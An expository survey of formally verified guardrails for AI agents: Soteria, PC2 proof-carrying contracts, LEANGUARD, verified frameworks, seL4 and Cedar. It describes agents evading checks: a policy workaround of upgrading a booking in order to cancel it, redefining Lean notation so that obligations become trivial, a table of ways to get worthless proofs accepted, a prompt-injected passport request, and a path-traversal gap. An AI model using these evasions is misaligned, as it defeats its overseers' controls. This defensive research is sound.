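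Nikolaou and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent that handles security alerts. One rule required the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. CaMeLoT rejected a plan that left a ticket open, while a simplified version of CaMeL allowed it. The researchers chose this rule and most of the others because CaMeL cannot express them, so the comparison does not show how often such failures occur in practice.

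Verification ensures that the plan includes the duty, but the model still has to carry it out. Soteria's monitor checks for unfulfilled duties at the end of a task. In strict mode, the runtime also prompts the model to continue until the plan reaches an end state.

### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 Toolathlon tasks. They compared it with the unguarded models, NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks contracts at run time. Soteria's conformance was 100% for every model and benchmark, while no other method exceeded 93%. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, with the best result from the other four methods in brackets.

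| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

Much of Opus's large gain in retail came from making required changes more often, rather than from blocking bad calls. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With Soteria, it did so in all of them, because the plan specified which tool to call and when.

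The Toolathlon results are much weaker. With Soteria, Opus completed eight of 43 tasks (18.6%) without violations, three more than the best alternative. Without Soteria, it completed 13 if violations are ignored. Haiku also completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. Plans and rules prevented violations on these long office and file tasks, but the agents left most of the tasks unfinished.

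Soteria costs more in conversations because the model writes a new plan after each message from the customer. The average cost per task in US dollars was:

| Model and method | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, unguarded | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | 0.125 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| Opus 4.6, unguarded | 0.318 | 0.370 | 0.972 |
| Opus 4.6, Soteria | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.431 |

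Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper on them because the agents wasted fewer steps. With Opus on airline tasks, planning took a median of 2.67 seconds per customer message, while carrying out the plan took 1.56 seconds.

### How much verification contributes

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. Each row includes everything in the rows above it:

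| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verification alone made little difference. GPT-5.4-mini's rise from 74% to 80% amounts to three of the 50 tasks, and Gemini's rise amounts to one. This is plausible because a verified plan has no effect when the model does not follow it. The monitor produced most of the improvement in conformance and success.

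The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor with an unverified plan or with no plan, so it doesn't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. AgentSpec is the nearest comparison, but a single run doesn't reliably show which system does better. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Soteria was allowed only three planning retries in those runs instead of eight, which probably lowered its success rate. Its conformance was still 100% in every run, compared with an average of 91.2% for AgentSpec.

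Soteria's conformance score, like Agent-C's, is measured against the same formulas it enforces. A score of 100% therefore shows that enforcement worked, but not that the formulas match the airline's policy.

In one of the unguarded airline runs, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the printed eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent could therefore upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that the customer has not flown, and cancel. If the upgrade met the payment rules, Soteria would verify that plan, its monitor would allow every call, and the run would count as fully conformant.

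## How an agent can prove that an action is allowed

Soteria relies on Dafny to find a proof for each plan, so a plan that follows every rule still fails verification if Dafny cannot find one. An operator could instead require the agent to supply the proof. The operator would then run software that only checks the proof. That software can be small, and the operator does not have to trust whatever found the proof.

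### Proof-carrying code

This division of work dates from the 1990s, when researchers wanted to let applications run their own code inside an operating system's kernel. Code there is fast but can access the whole machine, so one bad write can corrupt another program's data. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a scheme in which the kernel publishes a safety policy and an untrusted programmer supplies code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code without further checks.

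Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of a kernel table in which each application has an entry made up of a tag and some data. The application's code may read both, but it may write to the data only if the tag is not zero. In a slightly simplified form, the procedure is:

1. The kernel states what the code can rely on when it starts. This includes tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(data).
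2. A program works backwards through the code and collects the conditions under which it is safe. An instruction that writes to the data needs writable(data). If an earlier instruction skips the write when the tag is zero, the condition becomes tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(data).
3. The author proves that the kernel's guarantees imply the collected condition. Here the two are the same, so the proof is trivial. If the code did not test the tag first, the condition would be writable(data) alone, which does not follow from the guarantees.
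4. The kernel collects the condition again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes that condition.

Because of the fourth step, the kernel doesn't need to check who wrote the code. Altering the code in transit usually changes the condition, so the proof no longer matches it. If the proof does still match, the altered code is safe too.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than filters made safe by other methods. A simple program found all the proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops. Somebody has to supply a loop's invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Necula and Lee call automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

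### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which applies one rule of logic to what came before. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows its rule. Finding a proof is harder because there are many possible steps at every point, most of which don't lead to a proof, and the proof may need an intermediate statement that isn't in the goal. Similarly, in arithmetic, one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors takes many attempts.

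The gap between finding a proof and checking one is even wider in an expressive logic, where no program can decide for every statement whether it is true, but a program can still check any given proof. Necula estimated that a naive checker for his logical framework would take a couple of pages of code, which is far less code to trust than a program that searches for proofs.

Checking a proof can take a lot of computation, though. The proof may be extremely long, and some logics let a single step stand for a large calculation. Necula used a restricted version of his framework partly because checking in the full version can take exponential time in the worst case.

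### A proof for each tool call

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the idea to agents in a design they call PC2, short for Proof-Carrying Contracts. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

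No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so both sides agree in advance on a model and a prompt for rating hotels and accept the resulting ratings.

The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and attaches a proof to every tool call. The Airlock executes the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can correct the proof or try something else. The agent never has to prove anything about its whole plan, so it can change strategy after each result.

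In an invented session, the agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. An email then tells it to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. Finally, the agent tries to collect its fee before the consulate has granted the visa, and the Airlock rejects this as well. Each rejected call would have required the agent to prove a false statement, so the Airlock can block them without detecting the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

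### The obligation in symbols

The statement that the agent has to prove is called the obligation. It uses three definitions:

- A state s records everything the contract refers to, such as bookings, spending, messages and the time.
- C(s) means that every clause holds in state s.
- D(i, s, s′) is the tool model. It means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′ or end there.

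The tool model has to cover failures and timeouts, states partway through the call, and relevant changes that the agent did not cause, such as a hotel cancelling a room. It must include every possible outcome, though it may also include some that never happen.

A call is admissible in state s if two conditions hold:

∃s′. D(i, s, s′)

∀s′. D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

The first condition requires the model to admit at least one outcome, and the second requires every admitted outcome to satisfy the contract. Without the first, a call that the model does not cover would pass automatically, because "every outcome is safe" is true when there are no outcomes. The misspelled rule that approved every cancellation had the same flaw.

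A designer also uses the first condition to add a precondition to a tool. For example, the model of the tool that pays the agency's fee admits no outcome unless the agent has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, so the agent has to prove that it has done both to collect the fee. The Airlock then releases the money without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold it.

The agent usually doesn't know the exact state. It has a view v, which may hide some things, such as the contents of the passport. The obligation therefore covers every state that the agent cannot rule out:

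∀s. View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ⇒ admissible(i, s)

where s ranges over the states in which the contract is active. Suppose the agent could see its spending only to the nearest 100 EUR, and the figure was 1,500. The true total might be almost 1,550, so the agent could not prove that a further 500 EUR stays within the budget. The Airlock would reject the booking even if the true total was exactly 1,500.

### Time passes while the agent writes the proof

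The state may change while the agent writes a proof and the Airlock checks it. Each request therefore specifies a window n, and the proof must show that the call is admissible after any number of control steps from zero to n. A control step is a routine that the Airlock runs by itself between the agent's calls. If the proof is not ready within the window, the request expires.

Suppose the airline's 24-hour rule is a precondition of its cancellation tool, and a customer booked 23 hours and 58 minutes ago. If a control step can last up to 30 seconds, the obligation is true for a window of two steps, because the booking will then be at most 23 hours and 59 minutes old. It is false for a window of five steps, because the booking could pass the limit before the call runs. A longer window gives the agent more time to find the proof but makes the obligation harder to prove and can make it false.

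The control steps also protect the contract while the agent does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget B. The jobs keep costing money until they stop, and stopping them takes time. With b for the current bill, r for the highest rate at which it can rise and h for the time a shutdown needs, the clause on spending is

b + r·h ≤ B

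Suppose the budget is 1,000 EUR, the jobs cost up to 10 EUR a minute and a shutdown takes five minutes. The clause then reserves 50 EUR for the shutdown, and the agent cannot spend it. If control checks once a minute, it has to stop the jobs once the bill exceeds 940 EUR, because another minute could use up part of the reserve.

The main theorem states that, once a contract has started, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument is an induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, each control step preserves them, and so does each call with an accepted proof. The theorem makes four assumptions:

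- The checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The tool models include every state that the tools can reach.
- The control routine starts the contract correctly and preserves the clauses.
- The Airlock executes its algorithm as specified.

PC2 isolates the agent because the second assumption would be very hard to justify if the agent could act on the system in any other way. The theorem also covers only the recorded state, so it protects the family's actual money only if those records are correct.

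### A budget without a nightly cap

A conventional policy might protect the 2,000 EUR budget with a cap of 600 EUR a night. Three nights then cost at most 1,800 EUR, so the cap is safe, but it also rules out affordable trips. Ciliberto and colleagues consider one with an expensive first night:

| Night | Price | Total so far | Under the cap | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 EUR | 900 EUR | Reject | True, because 900 ≤ 2,000 |
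| 2 | 500 EUR | 1,400 EUR | Allow | True, because 1,400 ≤ 2,000 |
| 3 | 500 EUR | 1,900 EUR | Allow | True, because 1,900 ≤ 2,000 |

The contract states only the total, and the agent decides how to divide it. If each booking's price includes all fees, the proof for a booking consists of one addition and one comparison.

However, a monitor could allow the same three bookings without proofs by adding each proposed payment to the running total and comparing the result with 2,000 EUR. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a policy engine can enforce the exact rule if somebody has already derived it and a program can decide it. Both conditions are easy to meet for a simple budget. Proofs become more useful when the clauses are too complex for anyone to work out in advance which calls preserve them.

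The obligation also does not make the agent spend sensibly. An agent that pays 1,900 EUR for the first night satisfies the budget clause but probably can't afford the other two. The Airlock will not prevent this mistake, although the risk of losing the agent's fee gives the agency a reason to plan better.

### The most permissive safe gate

The budget example illustrates a general result about gates. A gate is any rule that determines whether a call may run, given the request and the view the request is based on. A gate is safe if every call it allows is admissible in every state from which the call might start. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the obligation is a safe gate and that no safe gate is more permissive, because any call a safe gate allows has a true obligation.

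The proof is short because the obligation is exactly what safety requires of a gate. One consequence is that if no program can decide a contract's obligations in general, every safe rule that a program can always evaluate must reject at least one safe call.

The result has several limits:

- **The tool model.** If the model allows for a 200 EUR surcharge that the hotel never charges, the obligation rejects bookings that would have stayed within the budget. It is the most permissive gate only relative to that model.
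- **The view.** A gate that remembers earlier views may be able to rule out more states and so allow more calls. PC2 can match it only if the contract's designer includes the relevant history in the state. The flown-status rule would need this too, because it depends on an earlier check.
- **Progress.** The result covers whether a call keeps the contract, not whether the agent can still finish the task afterwards.

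In practice, a more important limit is that the Airlock allows a call only if the agent supplies a proof in time, whereas the proposition is about calls whose obligations are true. In a sufficiently expressive logic, some true statements have no proof. An agent that is bad at finding proofs could therefore get less done under PC2 than under the cap of 600 EUR a night.

An operator can reduce this problem by proving once that a simple rule is safe. Any call that the rule allows can then be proved safe with little extra work, by evaluating the rule and applying the general proof. The agent could book most hotels under the cap this way and write a new proof only for the 900 EUR night.

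### Why the system must write the statement

A correct proof doesn't show that an action is allowed if it proves the wrong statement. In PC2, the Airlock itself therefore forms the obligation, the statement to be proved, from the contract, the tool models and the recorded view, just as Necula's kernel derived its own condition from the code. The agent supplies only the call, the window and the proof.

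Even this can fail if the agent can influence how the checker reads the statement. Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, which allows custom notation. A submission could redefine the notation in the obligation so that it means "True". A proof of "True" is valid but establishes nothing about the call. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents exploited notation this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs.

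Their remedy is to build the obligation directly in the internal language of Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, where submitted notation has no effect. Other systems that accept proofs from agents have added similar protections. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes agents for mathematical research, and *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that rewrite Lean functions to run faster and prove the new versions correct. Between them, they guard against several ways to get a worthless proof accepted:

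| What an agent could do | Protection |
|---|---|
| Weaken the theorem until it is easy to prove | *MechMath Agent Team* compares the statement with a saved copy |
| Leave a gap marked `sorry`, which Lean lets an author fill in later | *MechMath Agent Team* scans the code for such placeholders |
| Change the original function that the new one must match | *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* requires the original code to stay identical, byte for byte |
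| Prove one function correct but have the compiler run another | *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* forbids such substitutions |
| Settle a proof step by running compiled code, which the kernel does not check | *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* forbids the command that does this |
| Change what "equal" means for the values involved | *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* rejects definitions that do so |

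Like the lists of forbidden shell commands, this list may be incomplete. Building the statement in the kernel's language is more reliable because the agent then can't influence what the statement means. The Airlock must also run exactly the tool and input that appear in the obligation, and accept each proof for only one call.

The checker may contain a mistake, so an operator can run several independent checkers on the same statement and require all of them to accept the proof. The combined check is sound if at least one checker is sound and the software that combines their results works correctly. Since version 4.35, Lean has had an option to run several bundled checkers.

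### Checks that need no proof from the agent

An earlier prototype from 2025, formal confinement, required proofs for programs rather than for tool calls. A user states a precondition and a postcondition in Lean, and a model inside a closed environment writes a program and a proof that the program meets them. Only output with a valid proof can leave the environment. The prototype used Imp, a tiny teaching language with no access to files or networks, so it met most of Lampson's conditions for confinement almost automatically. A contract like the family's is much harder to handle because hotels, mail servers and other people can change the state during a call.

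In other recent systems, the operator's side does the proving. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must express its intended action as logical constraints, and an SMT solver tests whether the action could violate a fixed set of safety rules. If the solver finds that no violation is possible, the action goes ahead.

Wu and colleagues criticize proof-carrying code because it makes the model do extra reasoning and does not guarantee that the model's proof matches what actually runs. The first objection applies to PC2, but the second is weaker because the Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved and runs the same call that appears in it. Their own system has a similar problem if the agent's formal description of an action differs from the real one, so they have to assume that the two match. They also assume that each action leads to exactly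 one next state, which suits a bank ledger better than a hotel booking, while a PC2 tool model can allow many.

The check is an ordinary solver query, although the paper connects the method to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and describes blocked actions as logical paradoxes. The check works because the rules are simple enough for a program to decide.

Wu and colleagues tested their system against live models, which Ciliberto and colleagues did not. In a task with multi-step financial transfers, they report no successful attacks, no false alarms, and an average time of 0.44 milliseconds for the core calculation. In a simulated company network, an agent tried for 12 rounds to extract data and then gave up. Two scenarios are too few to show how often the solver would block legitimate work elsewhere.

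*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, but the agent makes ordinary tool calls and does not have to write proofs or formal descriptions. The host derives the facts that the policy needs from the service's own records, so an agent cannot get a call approved by claiming that the customer has agreed to it. A user's confirmation applies only to one exact proposal and one version of the data, and the agent can use it only once.

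The host also records each approved call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. This would help with refunds, where an agent might otherwise pay a customer twice after a timeout.

### Certificates that are records

The word "proof" has a different meaning in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026). Wang's system attaches a certificate to each important action, which he writes as

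C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a))

E(a) describes the action, including who is acting and under what authority. Q_r(a) contains receipts from the software that carried out the action, and Q_h(a) contains records of human approval. P(a) contains the information needed to replay the decision later, and I(a) contains references, such as cryptographic commitments, for checking the record's integrity.

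None of these parts is a logical argument about what the action can do. Suppose a supervisor at the airline mistakenly approves the cancellation of RES123, which the customer booked 26 hours ago. The certificate can be complete and authentic because the supervisor did approve the cancellation, but the cancellation still breaks the 24-hour rule. In PC2, if the rule is part of the contract, an approval can't replace the missing proof.

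Some certificates don't show that anything could have stopped the action. Wang's system also works with agent software that reports an action only after it has happened, and it labels such cases "observe only". Without this label, an auditor might take a recorded approval as evidence that somebody could have refused the action.

Wang evaluated the system on 96 traces, expanded from 24 initial cases, across four types of agent software. The tests measured whether the system sent actions to the right kind of review and kept its records stable. The certificates are best understood as audit evidence, and Wang does not claim that they prove safety. A company may well need such evidence in addition to a monitor or a proof checker, since neither one records who was responsible for a decision.

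### Whether models can find the proofs

PC2 moves the hardest work to the agent, so its usefulness depends on how quickly and reliably models can find proofs. The evidence on this is mostly indirect.

In the formal confinement prototype's toy setting, a proof cost between 1.5 and 4.2 times as much as the program it was about. The method did not work well with the leading models of 2025. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

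Newer work suggests that models can now produce large proofs about software. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which a language model used the Rocq proof assistant to develop a substantial proof that a compiler is correct. Unlike a compiler proof, though, a PC2 proof must be ready before its window closes. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* also leaves open whether models can write proofs about agents' actions, because it excludes functions that read files, use the network or call outside code, as an agent's tools do. Soteria's results don't measure how well models write proofs, because Dafny found the proofs there.

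Ciliberto and colleagues expect three things to make it easier for an agent to prove that an action is allowed. Lean can already prove routine statements about arithmetic and small numbers of cases automatically. The designers of a payment tool can prove its maximum charge once, and agents can reuse the result. And the agent can pass difficult statements to a separate model trained to find proofs, because the Airlock's verdict does not depend on what produced the proof.

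They have not yet tested this with live agents. Lean has checked the proofs of their theorems, which establish that the design is safe but not that an agent can work under it. They leave the practical evaluation to later work and suggest that it measure whether contracts capture what people want, how often requests expire before a proof is ready, and how much useful work the agent completes at what cost. It should also report rejected calls.

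PC2 is most likely to work soon for the contracts where it is least needed. In the family's contract, most obligations require the agent only to add up amounts or look up a recipient or a rating. Lean can probably prove these without much help from the model, but an ordinary monitor could enforce the same clauses. A convincing test of PC2 would use a clause that no simple rule can enforce without blocking many safe calls, and would show that agents can find the proofs in time.

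## How the enforcing software is itself verified

PC2's main theorem assumes that the Airlock executes its algorithm as specified, and monitors such as FORGE and Soteria depend on a similar assumption about their own code. A bug in a monitor can let a forbidden call through even if the rule is correct. Testing finds some of these bugs, but a model may produce a call that no test covered. Developers can instead prove once, before deployment, that the enforcing code follows its specification for every possible model output.

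### A model that may return anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies an agent framework, the software that receives the model's output and carries out its actions. The framework accepts only typed actions, which are values of a fixed data type that lists everything the framework can do for the agent, such as reading a file or calling a named tool. Each action leads to a boundary event, such as the file being read, or to an event with no effect if the framework refuses the action. A boundary policy states which events are allowed.

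The proof uses Dafny, the program verifier that checks Soteria's plans. The Dafny code declares the language model as a method that has a return type but no body. Dafny therefore assumes only that the model returns some typed action, and must prove that the framework obeys the policy for every such action. It does this by reasoning about a symbol that stands for any action, rather than trying each one. The result holds for a weak model, a much stronger one, and one that an attacker controls.

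### Refinement in two steps

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. The specification is a simple state machine, and the implementation model is closer to the real program, with its data structures and early exits. The implementation model refines the specification if everything it does matches something the specification allows.

Suppose the airline's framework must never refund a reservation twice. The specification keeps a set P of refunded reservations and pays only if the reservation is not in P. The implementation keeps a list L and searches it before each payment. The two states correspond if P contains exactly the reservations in L, which is true at the start because both are empty. The model then requests the same refund twice:

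| Action | Implementation | Specification | States afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund RES123 | Finds no entry, pays, adds RES123 to L | Pays, adds RES123 to P | L = ⟨RES123⟩, P = {RES123} |
| Refund RES123 | Finds the entry, refuses | Refuses | Unchanged |

After each step the outcomes match and the states still correspond. A refinement proof establishes this for every action and every pair of corresponding states. With s for a state of the specification and t for a state of the implementation, the condition is

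R(s, t) ∧ Impl(t, a, e, t′) ⇒ ∃s′, d. Spec(s, a, d, s′) ∧ R(s′, t′) ∧ Q(d, e)

R means that two states correspond, and Q means that two events match. If the implementation and the specification are in corresponding states and the implementation responds to action a with event e, the specification must be able to respond to a with a matching event d, and the new states must also correspond. By induction, every run of the implementation then has a matching run of the specification. Two more proofs complete the argument by showing that the specification obeys the policy for every sequence of actions and that a step matching a compliant step is itself compliant.

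Suppose a programmer saves memory by keeping only the latest refund in L. The two steps in the table would still work, so a test that repeats one refund would pass. But after refunds for RES123 and RES456, this implementation would refund RES123 again if asked. The specification has no step that matches this second refund, so the proof fails and exposes the bug.

### What the proof covers in PocketFlow

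Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework in which a workflow is a graph of steps and a loop moves from one step to the next. Their policy has three parts, which the framework obeys for every sequence of typed actions:

- Every file that the agent reads has a path under a configured workspace folder.
- Every tool that the agent calls is on an allowlist.
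- The number of steps stays within a configured limit.

These rules are much simpler than most of the airline's. The method could also handle the flown-status rule if the framework's state recorded earlier checks, since the policy may refer to that state.

The file rule may be weaker than it sounds. As printed, the theorem requires each path to start with the workspace's path. If the function compares paths as text, as its name suggests, `/work/../private/passengers.csv` would count as a file in `/work`, even though the two dots lead out of that folder. The proof would be correct, but the agent could read the passenger records unless other software resolved the path first or a sandbox blocked access to the file.

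The proof consists of six Dafny modules and covers an interface with four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney do not report its length in lines or how many hours of human work it took. An automated pipeline produced the specification, the implementation model and the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the writing and repairs. They ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that answers questions from retrieved documents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path. All the final proofs passed. Larger frameworks such as LangChain, which have dozens of kinds of action, are left for future work.

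### Keeping the pipeline honest

A model that writes both a specification and its proof could make the proof easy by specifying whatever the code already does. The specification would then include any bugs in the code, and the proof would still succeed. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney withhold the code from the step that writes the safety property. In that step, the model has only a description of the framework's interface and a fixed template. Later steps have access to the code but cannot weaken the property.

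The pipeline also tests each specification before the final verification:

1. Dafny must be able to read it and check its types within 30 seconds.
2. The pipeline removes most of the content from the proof. If Dafny still accepts it, the specification demands too little.
3. A model inserts a plausible error into the proof file, and Dafny must reject the result.

For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the model read the code while it wrote the property. This made little difference for the file-reading workflow, and the specification was not circular. In the document workflow, the template had no field for the documents that the agent reads. When the model could not see the code, it put the documents in the field for tool calls, so the allowlist rule applied to them. When it could see the code, it left that field empty. The rule that every entry must be on the allowlist then held because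 there were no entries, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read.

Both versions passed all three tests. Withholding the code therefore helped in this case, but a specification can pass them without covering the agent's most important action. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state, which would catch this omission.

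### What stays outside the theorem

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if a program can decide it from the typed action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system. The definition excludes anything that depends on what the model's words mean, including whether the agent is truthful, deceptive or manipulative. The framework could guarantee that the agent emails only the customer, but not that the email is true. The policy also applies to one step at a time, so it cannot require the agent to send the email eventually.

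The guarantee assumes that every outside effect passes through the typed interface, which is complete mediation under another name. It also leaves several components unverified:

- Ordinary code turns the model's text into typed actions.
- Dafny's compiler translates the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the result with permitted and forbidden actions, but no proof covers the translation.
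- The Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware may contain faults that bypass the framework.
- The tools may do anything once the framework has called them. The theorem establishes only that a tool is on the allowlist, so it offers little protection if that tool runs arbitrary shell commands.

An operator also has to run the Python that Dafny generated, because the proof does not apply to PocketFlow's original code.

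Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox underneath the framework to limit the damage from these gaps. However, they rank sandboxes as having only empirical support, citing Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Their ranking is fair for ordinary Linux containers, but developers have proved the isolation properties of some other systems.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel that leaves as much as possible to ordinary processes. File systems, network software and drivers run outside it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the kernel's size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. A process can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for that resource.

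seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes three connected results:

- The kernel's C code behaves only as its specification allows.
- In some configurations, the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does.
- The specification prevents a program from changing another program's data, interfering with its resources or learning its information without authorization.

Because the results connect, the isolation properties apply to the code that runs, not just to a design. They also hold for any program running on the kernel, including a script an agent has just written. According to Heiser, the original proof covered 8,500 lines of C, took 11 person-years and was 200,000 lines long. The full set of proofs now exceeds a million lines.

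The proven results vary by processor. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the isolation proofs for 64-bit Arm are now complete. For 64-bit Intel-compatible processors, seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only the correctness of the C code, without support for virtual machines. All the proofs apply to a kernel running on a single core.

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining assumptions. The hardware must work correctly, and so must about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality result does not cover timing channels, so a program could still leak data in one of the ways that Lampson described. The operator also has to distribute capabilities sensibly, because the kernel will not isolate two programs that have permission to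 write to each other's memory.

seL4's history shows how much these assumptions matter. The seL4 Foundation knows of no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but developers have found defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical flaw that let a program with enough permissions crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm. Verified configurations had the flaw too, because the proofs assume that the code for cache maintenance is correct. The same release fixed a flaw on Intel-compatible processors through which a virtual machine and its monitor could together run their own code inside the kernel. That flaw was in a configuration without proofs. For the next version, developers audited more of the unproved code, and Anthropic reported a number of the issues that they fixed.

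### The Cedar policy language

In Cedar, the access-policy language mentioned earlier, the proof is less closely tied to the code. An application queries Cedar to check whether a user may perform an action on a resource. Cedar allows the request exactly when at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does (Torlak, 2026, *SymCert*).

Cedar's developers maintain two versions of the software that makes this decision. They wrote one in Lean, where they can prove theorems about it, and the one that applications use in Rust. Slides by luxas.dev list five properties that they proved about the Lean version:

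- Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it.
- A "forbid" policy overrides any "permit" policy.
- The order of the policies makes no difference.
- Policies that pass Cedar's validator do not cause the errors that it is meant to prevent.
- Every evaluation finishes.

The developers test the Rust program against the Lean model by generating millions of random inputs and checking that both give the same answer, according to the Lean website. No refinement proof connects the two, so a bug in the Rust program could survive if no test input triggers it. While working on the proofs, the developers found and fixed four bugs in the validator, and automated testing helped them find 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

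This approach needs far less work than seL4's, because the core of the Lean model is only about 1,600 lines and the developers do not have to prove anything about 11,600 lines of Rust. The smaller workload makes the approach practical for a language that keeps changing.

Verified tools can help people check whether their policies are sensible, which Cedar's theorems do not show. Torlak's SymCert is a framework for building programs that analyse policies, for example to find out whether a set of policies denies every request. Such a program translates the question into logic for an SMT solver and turns any solution into a concrete, readable example. SymCert proves both translations correct but relies on the solver being correct. Torlak modelled and verified five analyses for an Amazon service in one working day. A demonstration tool based on them found possible mistakes in the policies of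 three of eight example applications.

Cedar decides each request from the policies and the data that the application supplies. It keeps no trace, so the airline's software would have to record the result of each flown-status check and include it with a cancellation request.

### What each theorem assumes

| | PocketFlow | seL4 | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the theorem covers | File reads, tool calls and number of steps, for any typed actions | Correctness of the C code and, on some processors, isolation between programs | Properties of the decision procedure in the Lean model |
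| Connection to the running program | Compilation from Dafny to Python, plus tests | Proof down to C, and to machine code in some configurations | Random tests that compare the Rust program with the model |
| Hardware | Trusted | Trusted, including caches and devices with direct memory access | Trusted |
| Compiler | Dafny's compiler and the Python runtime trusted | C compiler trusted unless a proof covers the machine code | Rust compiler trusted |
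| Configuration | Right workspace, allowlist and limit, and no route around the framework | A verified build, and capabilities that keep programs apart | Right policies and data, and an application that obeys the decision |

seL4 has the strongest connection between its theorem and the running program, but it has no concept of a refund or a cancellation. Cedar and PocketFlow can control such actions, though they run on a large amount of software that nobody has verified.

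### Proofs about isolation

Verified isolation is also reaching commercial cloud computing. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of Amazon's hypervisor that controls all access to the memory of customers' virtual machines. Amazon uses it for every virtual machine on its Graviton5 processors. The proofs, which AWS (2026) puts at 330,000 lines, establish that the component keeps each machine's data private and unaltered. They cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Outsiders currently have to rely on Amazon's own account, but the company plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

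If an operator gives an agent its own virtual machine on such a server, the proofs cover the separation between that machine and those of other customers. If the operator instead runs several agents in containers inside one virtual machine, the proofs do not cover the boundaries between the containers, because an ordinary Linux kernel enforces them.

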